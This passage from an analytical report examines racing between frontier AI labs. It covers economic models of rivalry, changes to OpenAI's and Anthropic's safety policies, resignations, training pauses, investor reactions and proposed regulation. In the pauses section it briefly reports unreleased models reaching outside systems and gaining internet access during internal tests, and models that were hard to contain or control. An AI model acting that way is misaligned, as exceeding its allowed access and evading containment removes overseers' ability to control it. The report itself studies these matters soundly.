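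Fudenberg and Koh also consider a danger that remains after everyone has stopped. A firm should then stop only if advancing raises its profits by no more than:

yearly increase in the risk ÷ (discount rate + current risk)

Suppose the discount rate is 10% and advancing adds 2 percentage points a year to the risk. If the current risk is 10% a year, the limit is 10%, and a firm that could raise its profits by 6% a year would stop. If the current risk is 40% a year, the limit is 4%, and the same firm would keep advancing. It has less to lose because it will probably not survive long anyway. As in Tan's model, a danger that a firm can't remove by stopping does little to restrain it.

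The models therefore differ mainly in what a developer achieves by holding back. In Tan's model, holding back achieves nothing, but in *Racing to Ruin* it can persuade the developer's only rival to stop. Leading labs watch each other closely and release AI models often, so they have chances to respond to a rival's restraint. But the makers of open-weight models are only months behind. If two leading labs stopped, another developer might soon reach the same danger, so each lab would have less reason to stop.

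### Three labs and a commercial prize

Gan (2026) takes a position between these extremes in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*. A lab that slows down reduces the danger, but it counts only part of the benefit. The model covers a "takeoff" period, from when AI can automate machine learning engineering until it surpasses human scientists in every field.

Three labs divide their computing power between serving customers, researching safety and making models more capable. Safety knowledge accumulates, so a year of safety research at the normal rate cuts the danger at every later stage to about 36% of what it would have been. A lab that goes slowly therefore reaches each level of capability with better protection, though it also spends longer there. A catastrophe at any lab would wipe out the value of all three.

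If the labs survive, they also compete for a commercial prize worth half of the industry's total value. A lab one year ahead of two rivals who are level with each other wins the prize 55% of the time, compared with a third of the time if all three are level.

Gan asks how much a month's delay would have to reduce the danger before a lab would accept it. He measures the danger by adding up the monthly risk of catastrophe over the whole takeoff. A common rule that maximises the labs' joint value would accept a month's delay that lowers this total by 0.25 percentage points. That only makes up for getting the money a month later. A racing lab requires about 8.3 points:

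- 0.25 points for getting the money later
- 0.5 points because its speed endangers all three labs, but it counts only its own loss
- 7.5 points because delay makes it less likely to win the prize

| | Computing power used for capability research | Length of takeoff | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three racing labs | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| Three labs, prize doesn't depend on speed | 0.33% | 55 months | 12% |
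| Common rule | 0.06% | 69 months | 5.8% |
| Common rule, at most 12 months' delay | 7.7% | 30 months | 47% |
| Two racing labs | 11% | 28 months | 53% |
| Four or five racing labs | 95% | 15 months | 81% |

The common rule nearly stops capability research at first. But Gan assumes that the labs' total computing power doubles every six months. After 69 months it has grown nearly 3,000-fold, so 0.06% of the new total is more than the labs' entire supply at the start.

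These results all assume that 5% of computing power goes to safety research. If every lab had to use 25%, the chance of catastrophe would be 4.1% under the common rule and 53.6% in a race. Racing labs would offset part of the added safety by raising capability research from 50% to 75% of their computing power, leaving nothing for customers.

The race is more dangerous than the common rule because the labs contest the prize and because each lab ignores the losses it may cause its rivals. How much of the difference comes from the contest depends on which of these two causes Gan removes first. Removing the contest first lowers the chance of catastrophe from 75% to 12%, which is 91% of the way to the common rule's 5.8%. If the labs instead start by counting all the danger that their own research adds, the chance falls to 33%, and removing the contest then lowers it to 5.8%. In that order, the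 contest accounts for only 39% of the total fall.

| Share of the difference explained by the contest | 75% chance of catastrophe in a race | 25% chance of catastrophe in a race |
|---|---|---|
| Contest removed first | 91% | 69% |
| Contest removed second | 39% | 20% |
| Average of the two | 65% | 44% |

The order matters because the two forces multiply each other. A lab that counts only a third of the harm it causes will accept three times as much danger for any given gain, including a better chance at the prize. At a starting risk of 25%, the contest accounts for less than half of the difference on average. The common rule would still lower the chance of catastrophe to 3.8%, but the reduction would be much smaller.

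These numbers describe a scenario, not a forecast. The 18 months, the 75% and the three companies all come from a worked example by the AI Futures Project. Gan assumes that racing labs use half of their computing power for capability research, then sets the strength of the contest at the level that would lead them to choose that share. The model therefore shows how strong the contest would have to be to make labs go this fast, and how much more slowly they would go under a common rule, but it doesn't test whether competition actually has this effect.

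The model also fails for some plausible inputs. If the chance of catastrophe at full speed is below about 12%, or takeoff takes less than about 13 months, no contest for the prize can make labs settle on the assumed pace. Gan cites surveys in which the median AI researcher put the risk from AI at 5% to 10%. Those surveys covered AI development in general, which should be less dangerous than a takeoff at full speed, but they still suggest that 75% is a high starting point.

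In the model, slowing down helps only because safety knowledge grows in the meantime. Without that growth, delay would just leave people exposed to dangerous systems for longer, so a racing lab wouldn't choose it and a common rule wouldn't require it. The common rule also serves only the labs' interests. It ignores harm to the public, which would favour going even slower, and the benefits to customers of getting better AI sooner.

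If one lab adopts the common rule's pace by itself, its two rivals cut their capability research from 50% to 35% of their computing power, and the chance of catastrophe falls to 57%. This reduction is about a quarter of what the common rule would achieve.

### How rivals might keep to a safe pace

In Gan's model, each lab chooses its pace only once, so no lab can respond to another's restraint. In Fudenberg and Koh's *Cooperating Against Catastrophe* (2026), two firms can speed up, slow down or pause at any time. Safety advances at a steady rate that neither firm controls. A disaster could end both firms' profits, but only while the more advanced firm is beyond what is safe.

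Suppose a firm advancing at full speed raises its own profits at a rate of 40% a year and lowers its rival's by 30%. Safety advances at half that speed, and the firms discount future profits by 12% a year. Suppose also that the risk of disaster does not depend on how far the firms go beyond what is safe.

| Yearly risk of disaster beyond the safe level | What firms that start level at the safe level can settle into |
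|---|---|
| Below 5% | Racing |
| 5% to 20% | Either racing or keeping to the safe pace |
| Above 20% | Keeping to the safe pace, but not both racing whatever happens |

Between 5% and 20%, the threat of a race can keep both firms at the safe pace. Each firm stays at that pace as long as the other does, and races forever if the other speeds up. The threat is credible because a firm whose rival is racing does better by racing too. But if both firms expect a race, neither can end it by slowing down alone. The firm that slowed down would get a short period of safety and lose its lead.

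Secrecy weakens the threat. If a firm can develop a stronger model internally before its rival finds out, it can build a lead that the rival may never make up. With these numbers and a risk of 6% a year, firms can keep to the safe pace only if each learns of the other's progress within about 11 months. At 10% a year, they can tolerate a delay of about four and a half years. Above 20%, no delay is too long, because the danger alone keeps a firm from abandoning the safe pace.

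Hidden progress therefore makes restraint harder in Fudenberg and Koh's model, whereas in Armstrong and colleagues' model more knowledge makes the race more dangerous. The results differ because Armstrong and colleagues' teams choose their safety once and can't react to their rivals. Fudenberg and Koh's firms can use what they learn to punish a rival for breaking away, which makes rivals less likely to try.

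A risk too small to stop the firms from racing can still be very large for everyone else. If the risk of disaster were 4% a year, the two firms in this example would race, although the chance of a disaster within 20 years would be about 55%. They count only their own lost profits, and at a discount rate of 12%, a dollar of profit 20 years from now is worth about nine cents to them today.

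## What competition has done to safety practice in the labs

Competition has most clearly affected the labs' written safety policies. OpenAI has reserved the right to loosen its safeguards if a rival releases a dangerous system without comparable protection, and Anthropic has withdrawn a promise to stop training if its safety measures fell behind. It is harder to tell whether the labs also test their models less carefully, because most of that evidence comes from current and former employees. In the second half of 2026, both labs slowed down several times, although their rivals had not agreed to do the same.

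Rivalry between firms is only one possible cause of such changes in safety practice. Investors may demand faster growth, executives may worry that China will get ahead, or a lab's leaders may disagree with their critics about how dangerous the models are. Outsiders rarely see the documents that would show the cause, such as board minutes, funding agreements and dated launch plans.

### Less time to test new models

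OpenAI finished training GPT-4 in August 2022 and spent about seven months testing and adjusting it before releasing it in March 2023. In April 2025, people familiar with the company's testing told the Financial Times that staff and outside testers now had days to test models, when they had once had months. METR, an independent group that tested OpenAI's o3 model, noted in its published results that it had relatively little time to do so.

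Only the GPT-4 dates and METR's remark are on the record. A shorter review also isn't necessarily a worse one, because automated tests, which OpenAI now uses heavily, can do in hours what once took people weeks. But these tests mostly look for dangers that someone has already thought of. A tester who needs two months to discover an unexpected ability will miss it if she has only a week.

In October 2024, Anthropic extended the maximum interval between full assessments from three months to six for models it was still improving. It said the shorter interval had forced teams to put frequent tests ahead of thorough ones.

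Labs have a commercial reason to hurry. On OpenRouter, the marketplace that Zhang and colleagues studied, a typical frontier model loses three quarters of its share within 20 weeks. A lab that still tested every model for seven months would release each one after its rivals had moved on to newer models.

Bloomberg Businessweek reports that in February 2025, senior safety staff at Anthropic warned its chief executive, Dario Amodei, that without the right safeguards Claude 3.7 Sonnet could help someone create bioweapons. The launch was days away, and competitors were rushing out their own models. Anthropic released the model on February 24 with its existing level of safeguards. The warning came very late, but it did reach the person who could stop the launch. Rivalry probably explains the hurry in cases like this better than pressure from investors does. A test plan showing how many weeks the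 testers asked for, and how many they had left after a competitor's announcement, would be much better evidence than this account.

### OpenAI's clause about rivals

OpenAI's main safety policy, the Preparedness Framework, sets the safeguards a model needs at each level of danger. Under a provision added in April 2025, OpenAI "may adjust our requirements" if another frontier developer "releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards". OpenAI would first have to confirm that the risks had really changed, announce the adjustment publicly, and conclude that it would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It would also have to keep its own safeguards "more protective", presumably than the rival's.

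Fortune (2025) reported criticism of the clause and quoted Max Tegmark, president of the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on dangers from AI. The conditions are fairly strict, but the one about overall risk may be easier to meet than it looks. Suppose two labs have models that could help someone build a weapon. An attacker needs only one model with weak safeguards, so the yearly chance of an attack is 2% if both labs have strong safeguards, 9% if one has weak safeguards and 10% if both have weak safeguards. Once the first lab has weakened its safeguards, the second adds only one percentage point by doing the same. Restoring strong safeguards would then reduce the risk by one point if one lab did it alone, and by eight if both did.

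The clause would not let OpenAI go first in this example. The clause is good evidence that OpenAI planned for a rival to lower the standard, but it doesn't show that a rival has made OpenAI lower its own. OpenAI promised to announce any adjustment it made under the clause, so an announcement would be the document to look for, and OpenAI does not appear to have published one.

In May 2026 OpenAI published its *Frontier Governance Framework*, which covers models subject to European law. The older Preparedness Framework stayed in use alongside it. In August OpenAI began rewriting the older framework, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026).

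### How Anthropic gave up its promise to pause

Anthropic published the first Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023. OpenAI issued its own framework that December and Google DeepMind followed in May 2024, so Anthropic's example may have spread good practice for a time. The most important commitment in Anthropic's original policy, as quoted by PC Gamer, was that it "implicitly requires us to temporarily pause training of more powerful models" if Anthropic's models advance faster than its ability to follow the necessary safety procedures.

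The commitment ended on February 24, 2026, when Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) took effect. Williams and Freund, in *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, call it the policy's most significant update yet. The new version separates the measures Anthropic plans to take regardless of its rivals from those it thinks the whole industry should adopt. The industry-wide measures are stricter, and Anthropic writes that "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally".

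Anthropic's current *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) argues that if one developer paused while others carried on without strong protections, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace", and the one that paused could no longer do useful safety research. Anthropic says "this situation has not yet arisen", but thinks it likely enough to prepare for.

Anthropic told Business Insider that the decision reflected "heightened competition" and a lack of effective regulation, Firstpost reports. An Anthropic executive told TIME that unilateral commitments made no sense "if competitors are blazing ahead", according to Semafor.

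Anthropic still promises to delay "highly capable" models in some circumstances, depending on what it knows about its rivals. These are roughly models that could replace its entire research staff or double the pace of AI progress.

| Situation | What Anthropic promises |
|---|---|
| It has such a model, or soon will, and clearly no competitor will soon | To delay as needed until it can argue strongly that catastrophic risk is contained, while it has a significant lead |
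| Every competitor with such a model, or close to one, has strong safety measures | To match or exceed those measures, and delay until it does |
| A competitor has a much better safeguard that Anthropic could copy at similar cost | To make a significant effort to match it, but not necessarily to delay |
| A competitor with weak safeguards is close behind or ahead | No specific promise to delay |

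The last row is a gap in the policy, and it describes the race most people worry about. Anthropic may often be in that situation. Amodei writes that the leading American companies are "rarely more than a few months apart", so Anthropic would seldom have a clear lead. The second row requires strong evidence about every relevant competitor, and labs would find it hard to get such evidence about each other's unreleased models. Anthropic adds that it would "strongly consider pausing" in cases the table doesn't cover, but that leaves the decision to its own judgement.

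Anthropic's argument that pausing alone could make the world less safe is plausible but not certain. Tan's model supports it because the rival in that model deploys an equally dangerous system anyway. But in Gan's model, a lab that slows down alone lowers the chance of catastrophe from 75% to 57%, partly because its rivals then feel less need to hurry. The argument is stronger if Anthropic does much more safety research than the labs that would overtake it.

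The new policy also makes it harder for Anthropic to use competitors as an unspoken excuse. If Anthropic thinks the industry's systems are very dangerous but goes ahead partly because its own model adds little to the risk, it must publish a comparison with its rivals. If that argument plays a major role in the decision, the board and the trust that elects most of its members must approve the risk report, which normally needs approval only from the chief executive and one other officer. In Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, the case that misaligned models pose little danger rests on eight claims, none of them about competitors.

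Besides competition, Anthropic gives another reason for rewriting its Responsible Scaling Policy. It argues that nobody can yet specify in advance which tests or safeguards will be right for much more capable models. Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, thinks the company is "basically giving up on hard commitments", though he prefers an open admission to breaking them silently. He also raises the possibility that Anthropic was already deciding this way, in which case the rewrite changed less than it seems to.

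The stated reasons for some earlier loosening did not involve rivals. On May 14, 2025, Anthropic narrowed its next level of security so that it no longer required protection against sophisticated insiders. It said the relevant dangers came from large numbers of users or from AI systems themselves, rather than from staff stealing a model. Eight days later it released Claude Opus 4, the first model under that level. The explanation may be right, but a company that was late with its security work would also have had a reason to make the change.

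The evidence that competition changed safety practice is strongest for Anthropic's decision to drop its promise to pause, because the company itself cited competition. That reason is also convenient, since blaming competitors is easier than admitting that the promise was too vague or would soon cost too much to keep. Board papers from before February 2026 could show whether Anthropic expected one of its next models to trigger the promise, and whether any investor had asked about it.

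### Accounts from inside the labs

Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic in September 2026. He had spent three years working on pretraining, the first and largest stage of building a model, at OpenAI and then Anthropic. He wrote in his resignation post that neither company was acting responsibly and that they were "racing straight to self-improving superintelligence and gambling with our lives" (Hopkins 2026, *An Anthropic Researcher Quit Over AI Extinction Risk*).

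Evan Hubinger, Anthropic's head of alignment science, replied publicly that Coxon was correct and that Anthropic had no plan yet (Stanciuc, 2026, *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*). Hubinger put the risk of human extinction within a decade above 10% but judged current models low-risk (Center for AI Safety, *AISN #81*, September 2026). His reply is stronger evidence than Coxon's resignation, because a senior employee still at the company had much less reason to exaggerate than someone explaining why he had quit.

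Amodei published *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) within days. He agreed that "a race to the bottom, spurred by commercial incentives" could make the dangers worse, and called for slower progress. He did not accept that Anthropic had been irresponsible, and wrote that it had tried to put caution before speed.

David Robinson spent three and a half years at OpenAI and led the writing of the safety reports for 12 launches. In an October 3 essay in The Atlantic, he argued that the sprint from one launch to the next left too little room for care, according to *OpenAI safety leader who led 12 launch reports quits* (The News International, 2026). He told National Public Radio that the "culture is broken" (Simon, 2026, *Ex-OpenAI safety lead David Robinson warns of 'broken' tech culture*).

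Robinson objected mainly to what OpenAI calls iterative deployment: releasing systems, looking for problems and improving the safeguards. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Safety Employee Resigns, Saying the Company's 'Culture Is Broken'* (2026) reports his view that this approach "by its very nature, guarantees periodic failures", and that the failures grow as systems become more capable. His example was a breach of computer systems at Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. OpenAI replied that it keeps strengthening its safety and security practices.

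Coxon's description is consistent with a race, but OpenAI's own beliefs could explain Robinson's at least as well. The company was already defending gradual release as the safest way to learn about its models before ChatGPT made AI a mass business. Competition may have shortened the time between releases, but OpenAI might have worked by trial and error even without it.

Neither man published internal documents. People who resign in protest also don't represent a lab's staff well, though those who stay often own shares and may be reluctant to speak. The records of OpenAI's launch decisions would be the most useful evidence, since they might show whether Robinson's colleagues asked for more time and what answer they got.

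In 2023, OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power to a new "superalignment" team, which was to find ways to control AI far more capable than people. The team received only about 1% to 2%, on old hardware, according to a New Yorker investigation summarised by Tech Brew. Rivalry could explain such a shortfall, because chips used for safety research can't train the next product. But Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, told the magazine that his "vibes don't match a lot of the traditional AI-safety stuff", so he might have put the chips elsewhere even without competitors.

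### Pauses and withheld models

The labs have also given up time, and probably revenue, for safety.

| 2026 | What the lab stopped | Reason it gave |
|---|---|---|
| August | OpenAI's largest planned run of reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) | An unreleased model had reached outside systems during internal tests of its hacking ability |
| September 20 to October 1 | OpenAI's training and evaluation of its most capable models | A research model had gained limited access to the internet |
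| Late September | OpenAI's release of a new model | Safety concerns |
| November to January 2027 | Anthropic's pretraining of its next frontier model, by at least six weeks | Time to improve security and alignment |

In the August pause, a written policy may have worked as intended. eWeek reports that OpenAI's models had reached the "Critical" threshold for hacking. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* requires safeguards for such models during development, even if the company has no plans to release them.

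OpenAI's September pause is harder to reconcile with the claim that no lab can stop alone. On September 11, *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible* (Siddiqui, 2026) reported that Altman had discussed a voluntary pause coordinated with rival labs, and that agreement might be difficult. Nine days later OpenAI paused without an agreement. Its *Managing frontier AI risk* describes the safeguards that followed, and frontier training now has no live connection to the internet. During the pause, OpenAI wrote in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* that developers should have to document a frontier run's safety "before continuing" it. *OpenAI scraps release of new model over safety concerns* (Otago Daily Times, 2026) reported that the company also dropped the release of a new model.

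The 11-day pause was short, and OpenAI released its flagship GPT-6.2 Astra only about six weeks after it ended. OpenAI may also have given up less than it seems. Siddiqui reports that the company was so short of computing power in September that it stopped accepting new customers for its $200 subscription, so chips that were not training a model could have served paying users. The incidents are the best explanation for both pauses, since a lab that can't contain a model has reason to stop regardless of what its rivals are doing. OpenAI's incident reports and a log of what its chips did during those 11 days would show how much it gave up.

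Anthropic's delay had no such trigger. *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (Ortutay, 2026) quotes Amodei's explanation that the company wanted "to hold ourselves to a higher standard of safety." *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* (Rojas, 2026) reports that the company also moved more than 100 technical staff from improving its models to projects that include alignment. Anthropic has also paused the general release of new advanced models (Eadicicco, 2026, *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*).

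Amodei calls the six-week training delay "very substantial" in such a close race (Lotz, 2026, *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*). Anthropic has not published when the chips, data and staff would have been ready. If they were ready in November, the company gave up six weeks of progress, but if they would not have been ready until late December, it gave up very little. An internal schedule from October would settle this.

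Anthropic's own beliefs seem the best explanation for the delay, but another possible one is the mounting criticism it faced from AI safety researchers, whom it needs to recruit. Amodei argues that this kind of pressure can make rivals compete on safety. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), he describes asking new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which of Anthropic's practices had persuaded them. "Almost without fail", he writes, those companies then took more interest in the practice. He offers no figures, and the recruits' letters would be hard to collect, but the effect is plausible in a business that depends so heavily on a few hundred researchers.

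He also claims that Anthropic has often given up revenue or "substantial chunks of our commercial lead" for its mission. But he rejects a full stop to AI development, in part because "we must not allow authoritarian states to build AI first". National rivalry limits how far he is willing to slow down, even if it doesn't explain why Anthropic dropped its earlier promise.

Axios reported on November 24, in *Anthropic, OpenAI employees fear models are too unsafe to release*, that Anthropic and OpenAI had models far more powerful than their public ones that had been hard to contain or control in internal tests. Many employees no longer believed the strongest models could be released safely. Some thought the problem was fixable, and others wanted training to stop. OpenAI responded that new safety requirements could slow its releases, and Anthropic said it might slow down or hold back.

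A lab that withholds a model loses sales, but it can still use the model to speed up its own research, and its rivals can't test or copy it. Staff at both labs were debating whether to keep future models for internal use only, and Anthropic pointed out that this would not make a model safe. So a company might withhold a model out of caution and still advance just as fast. Records of how much the lab used the model for research would show whether withholding it was only a precaution or also gave the lab an advantage.

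Anthropic has begun to limit this kind of use, though only slightly. After training a model that advances the frontier, it will wait 14 days before using it to improve future models. Amodei calls the wait experimental, and it isn't in the company's formal policy. On December 2, Anthropic (2026) still listed Version 3.4 of that policy, from July, as current. The company plans to add a policy on the pace of development by January 15, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Plans AI Development Pace Framework by Jan. 15, 2027* (2026).

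### A Chinese lab that made its model worse at hacking

Moonshot, a Chinese lab, removed material about cyberattacks from the training data of Kimi K3.1 Pro, which it released in October 2026. The Next Web, in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*, reports that this lowered the model's score on a hacking test from 90.5% to 81%, so the model failed twice as many tasks. American executives often justify their speed by saying they expect Chinese developers to be less careful, but Moonshot's decision doesn't fit that expectation.

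Moonshot had particular reason for caution because it planned to let anyone download the model, after which it could no longer monitor how people used it or block dangerous requests. Removing knowledge is one of the few safeguards that stay with a downloaded model, although a determined user could train some of that knowledge back in.

Moonshot gave up some capability, but not much. Its previous model had scored 33%, so the new one was still far better at hacking. Sebastian Raschka noted in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (2026) that Kimi K3.1 Pro still led the open-weight models on Artificial Analysis's Progress Index in early December.

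Moonshot may have made the decision because of its own beliefs, to avoid blame for an attack, or under pressure from the Chinese government. A written instruction from a regulator would be evidence of government pressure. An internal memo comparing the two versions' appeal to customers would show whether Moonshot expected the decision to lose it any business.

### Whether investors would accept a longer delay

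No public document appears to show an investor asking a lab to cut its safety work. But a lab could cut that work unasked if it expected investors to withhold money after a delay.

Anthropic's share sale in November is weak evidence that investors would accept a slowdown. They paid more than the suggested price in a record $81 billion offering, two months after Amodei had called for a slowdown, but they may have bought because they didn't expect one. Amodei was addressing the whole industry, and Anthropic had not offered in its filing to slow down alone, so a shareholder could reasonably have concluded that nothing would happen soon.

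Even buyers who took the essay seriously might have paid nearly the same price. If they saw a 10% chance of a slowdown that would cut Anthropic's value by 30%, that would lower the price by 3%. Strong demand could easily have hidden a discount of that size, since the shares sold at $83, about 12% above the middle of the range the company first suggested. A slowdown that applied to every lab also might not hurt Anthropic much, because the company would spend less on computing power and keep its customers for longer.

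Investors had one more warning on the eve of the listing. Techkoll's *Anthropic har aktiverat en del av sitt säkerhetsramverk inför börsintroduktionen* (2026) summarises a Financial Times report from that time that Anthropic had activated part of its Responsible Scaling Policy. But Anthropic didn't reveal the training delay until November 30, 11 days after trading began, so the first buyers could not have taken it into account.

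The market's response to that delay is better evidence, because Anthropic was actually slowing down and its rivals had not promised to. Its shares rose on the news (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model*), so shareholders evidently didn't see a six-week delay as a disaster. If the delay moved all of Anthropic's future profits back by six weeks, it would cost shareholders about 1.2% of the company's value at a discount rate of 10%, or between $15 billion and $20 billion. Other news could outweigh a loss of that size on any given day. Customers could also keep using Anthropic's existing models, and some investors may have taken the pause as a sign that the unreleased ones were very powerful.

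They may also have expected other labs to follow. *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026) discusses OpenAI's interest in pacing development alongside Anthropic's. The delay would cost much more if rivals used it to take customers. At the rate Zhang and colleagues measured, a frontier model on OpenRouter loses about 30% of its market share in six weeks. Most of Anthropic's large customers would switch more slowly, but a six-month delay could cost the company far more than six months of profit.

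A longer delay would also strain Anthropic's contracts. Its computing and infrastructure bill was $9.9 billion in the third quarter, or roughly $4.6 billion for six weeks, and it would owe much of that whether or not it trained a new model. It could use only some of the idle chips to serve customers or study safety. Investors can also put pressure on a lab through funding terms, without mentioning safety. Amazon's next $15 billion, for example, depends on Anthropic meeting targets for computing capacity, which a long halt in training might make harder to reach.

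Anthropic could test its shareholders' patience more freely than OpenAI, because it had just raised a great deal of money and its shareholders can't outvote its founders. OpenAI still depends on new capital. The terms of OpenAI's next funding round, compared with those it was offered before the September pause, would be better evidence of investors' patience than any share price. The hardest test would come if a lab paused for six months while its competitors kept releasing models, and then had to ask investors for more money.

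## Rules and ownership arrangements that could weaken the race

A lab hurries because it gains by being early and bears only part of the harm if something goes wrong. Governments could limit its speed directly, reduce what it gains by being early, or make it pay more for the harm it causes. Founders and investors can also change who makes the lab's decisions. The one agreement that all the leading American labs have signed does none of these things directly.

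### One careful lab and a common rule

In Gan's model of three racing labs, a lab that slows down alone makes everyone safer, but by much less than a rule binding all three would.

| Share of computing power used for capability research | Chance of catastrophe if one lab adopts it | Chance of catastrophe if all three must |
|---|---|---|
| 50% (the race) | 75% | 75% |
| 10% | 68% | 52% |
| 5% | 65% | 40% |
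| 0.06% | 57% | 6% |

One careful lab out of three achieves between 27% and 30% of what the rule would achieve. If it slows down to 10%, its rivals slow down too, but only from 50% to 46%. When one lab slows down slightly, its rivals do the same only if the prize is worth more than three times what each lab would have without it. If the prize is worth less than that, they speed up. In Gan's example, the prize is worth exactly three times as much.

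A promise by all three labs to move at the slowest pace in the table wouldn't hold without enforcement. At that pace, one more month of delay reduces the danger by far less than a racing lab would require to accept the delay, so each lab would gain by breaking the promise.

### Proposals to set a pace

On July 28, 2026, more than 1,100 employees of AI companies published an open letter, *Pacing the Frontier*. They asked the American government to back an international effort to build tools that could "deliberately pace" automated AI development. They requested the means to slow down, such as ways to check what a data centre is doing, but did not call for a slowdown. By late September, Fudenberg and Koh counted more than 1,300 signatories.

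Dario Amodei went further in November with *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, which outlined a law that would require risk assessments and outside testing, put evaluators inside the labs, and let the government block risky training. A lab would also have to wait, perhaps 60 to 90 days, before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. Mowshowitz reads Anthropic's share prospectus to mean that the company accepts the embedded evaluators but makes the rest depend on the whole industry.

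The wait would directly slow AI development. If AI advanced through four such models before surpassing human scientists, waits of 60 to 90 days each would add eight to twelve months. In Gan's model, the best common rule that delays the labs by at most a year lowers the chance of catastrophe from 75% to 47%. But labs could use their older models to do research during Amodei's waiting period, so the actual delay and the gain in safety would probably be smaller.

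Congress had three major AI proposals before it in early December, according to Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026). All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department that could block dangerous models. Representative Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act would set no binding federal safety standards. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require developers to get approval before releasing an advanced model. The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft, would place government evaluators inside the companies, make developers liable for some harm to outsiders, and let the government limit how fast capabilities grow.

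Requiring approval before release would slow the race less than it might seem, because a lab waiting for permission to sell a model may still be able to use it to build the next one. The lab would lose sales, but its research would not slow much. Only the SAFE AI Act would clearly let the government set the speed of development, and most of its measures would start 18 months after it passed. If Congress passed it in January 2027, those measures would start in mid-2028. The AI Futures Project now expects AI to be able to replace the best human AI researchers before then, in 2027.

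### Why the White House Accord leaves speed alone

On September 29, 2026, President Trump and the heads of six companies (OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and xAI) signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Each company agreed to monitor its models' capabilities and alignment, set up an internal team to check that the controls work, hire an outside auditor, and have an independent board committee oversee the results. The Accord is voluntary and sets no penalties. Reuters reported in December that the companies had until the end of the year to form the internal teams and hire the auditors.

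Gan finds that the Accord would not slow the race, because each lab still chooses how much computing power to devote to making its models more capable. A lab that speeds up still improves its chance of winning and bears only a third of the danger it adds.

Audits could make the labs safer at a given speed, but in Gan's model the labs respond by going faster, which cancels part of the gain. Suppose audits make safety research 25% more productive. If the labs didn't react, the chance of catastrophe would fall from 75% to 63%. Because they raise capability research from 50% to 61% of their computing power, it falls only to 66%. If audits instead led every lab to double the share of its computing power used for safety research, from 5% to 10%, the chance would fall to 67.5%.

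That is still a useful reduction, and Gan's model may understate what auditors can do, because its labs never respond to one another. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, two firms can hold each other to a safe pace if each learns soon enough what the other has built. An auditor who sees unreleased models could help them learn this sooner, but the Accord doesn't require anyone to publish the results. The Accord's text mentions that it could become law, which would make the audits compulsory but still leave each lab free to choose its speed.

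### Capture, competition law and foreign rivals

David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called Amodei's November plan "regulatory capture", Axios reported in *AI leaders beg* (2026). The worry is that leading labs will help write rules that keep newcomers out. Rules that cost $50 million a year to meet would take less than 0.1% of Anthropic's current revenue but half the revenue of a lab with $100 million in sales. A rule that slowed everyone equally would also keep today's leaders ahead.

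Sacks may well be right that the leading labs would benefit. They also benefit from the common rule in Gan's model, mainly because they are more likely to survive, so their support doesn't show that a rule is bad for the public. The rule's design matters more than who supports it. A wait that applied only to much stronger models would bind the leaders first and give the labs behind them time to catch up, while a licence that every small developer had to buy would weigh most on those developers and make it harder for them to catch up.

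Labs that agreed on a pace could break competition law, since an agreement to delay better products can look like a cartel. Gan points to guidance from the American Justice Department, which judges qualifying joint research and standard-setting under a "rule of reason", weighing the benefits against the damage to competition. Even the Accord may raise concerns, because its signatories have agreed to meet regularly to set standards. Gan would treat agreements on safety and research speed differently from agreements on prices or output, but does not claim that an exemption would be harmless. Customers would get more computing power while research slowed, but would wait longer for better models. Companies would have less to fear from competition authorities if the law limited the speed of research than if they agreed on a limit in private.

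Gan's model leaves out Chinese labs, which an American law would not bind. If those labs were a year behind, American labs could slow down by up to a year without falling behind them. The rule limited to 12 months is therefore a better guide to what the United States could achieve alone than the much slower rule. The case for going slower depends on an agreement that both countries can verify is being followed.

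Tan considers how checks such as chip monitoring and independent audits would affect a race. A leader that can see its rival is far from a deployable system can take its time. But a rival that sees the leader about to finish may rush out an unsafe system of its own. Good monitoring could therefore reduce the pressure to rush early in a race but make the end more dangerous, unless the loser would also benefit from the leader's success.

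### Paying the runner-up

In the earlier entry example, the first of two firms to enter wins a prize worth 100, and the cost of entry falls by 30% a year. A firm with no rival would wait 6.9 years, but the threat of preemption brings entry forward to 2.3 years and wipes out the gain. Now suppose the winner has to give the runner-up part of the prize. Each firm tries to enter first as long as winning pays better than losing, and the two pay the same when:

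cost of entry = 100 − 2 × runner-up's payment

| Runner-up's share | Years until entry | Cost of entry | Each firm's gain in today's money |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 2.3 | 100 | 0 |
| 25% | 4.6 | 50 | 16 |
| 37.5% | 6.9 | 25 | 19 |

If the winner gives the runner-up 37.5% of the prize, it keeps 62.5, pays 25 to enter and has 37.5 left, the same as the runner-up. Neither firm has a reason to enter earlier, and together they gain as much as a single firm would. A larger share delays entry further, to 8.8 years at about 43%. Above that, each firm would rather be the runner-up, so each waits for the other to enter. With three firms, the winner would have to give each loser 25, half the prize in total, to bring entry back to 6.9 years.

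Tan reaches a similar result for a race to deploy AGI. Tan's threshold is the share at which a player deploys only if the expected benefit to both players covers the expected harm to both:

runner-up's share = expected loss ÷ (cost of deployment + 2 × expected loss)

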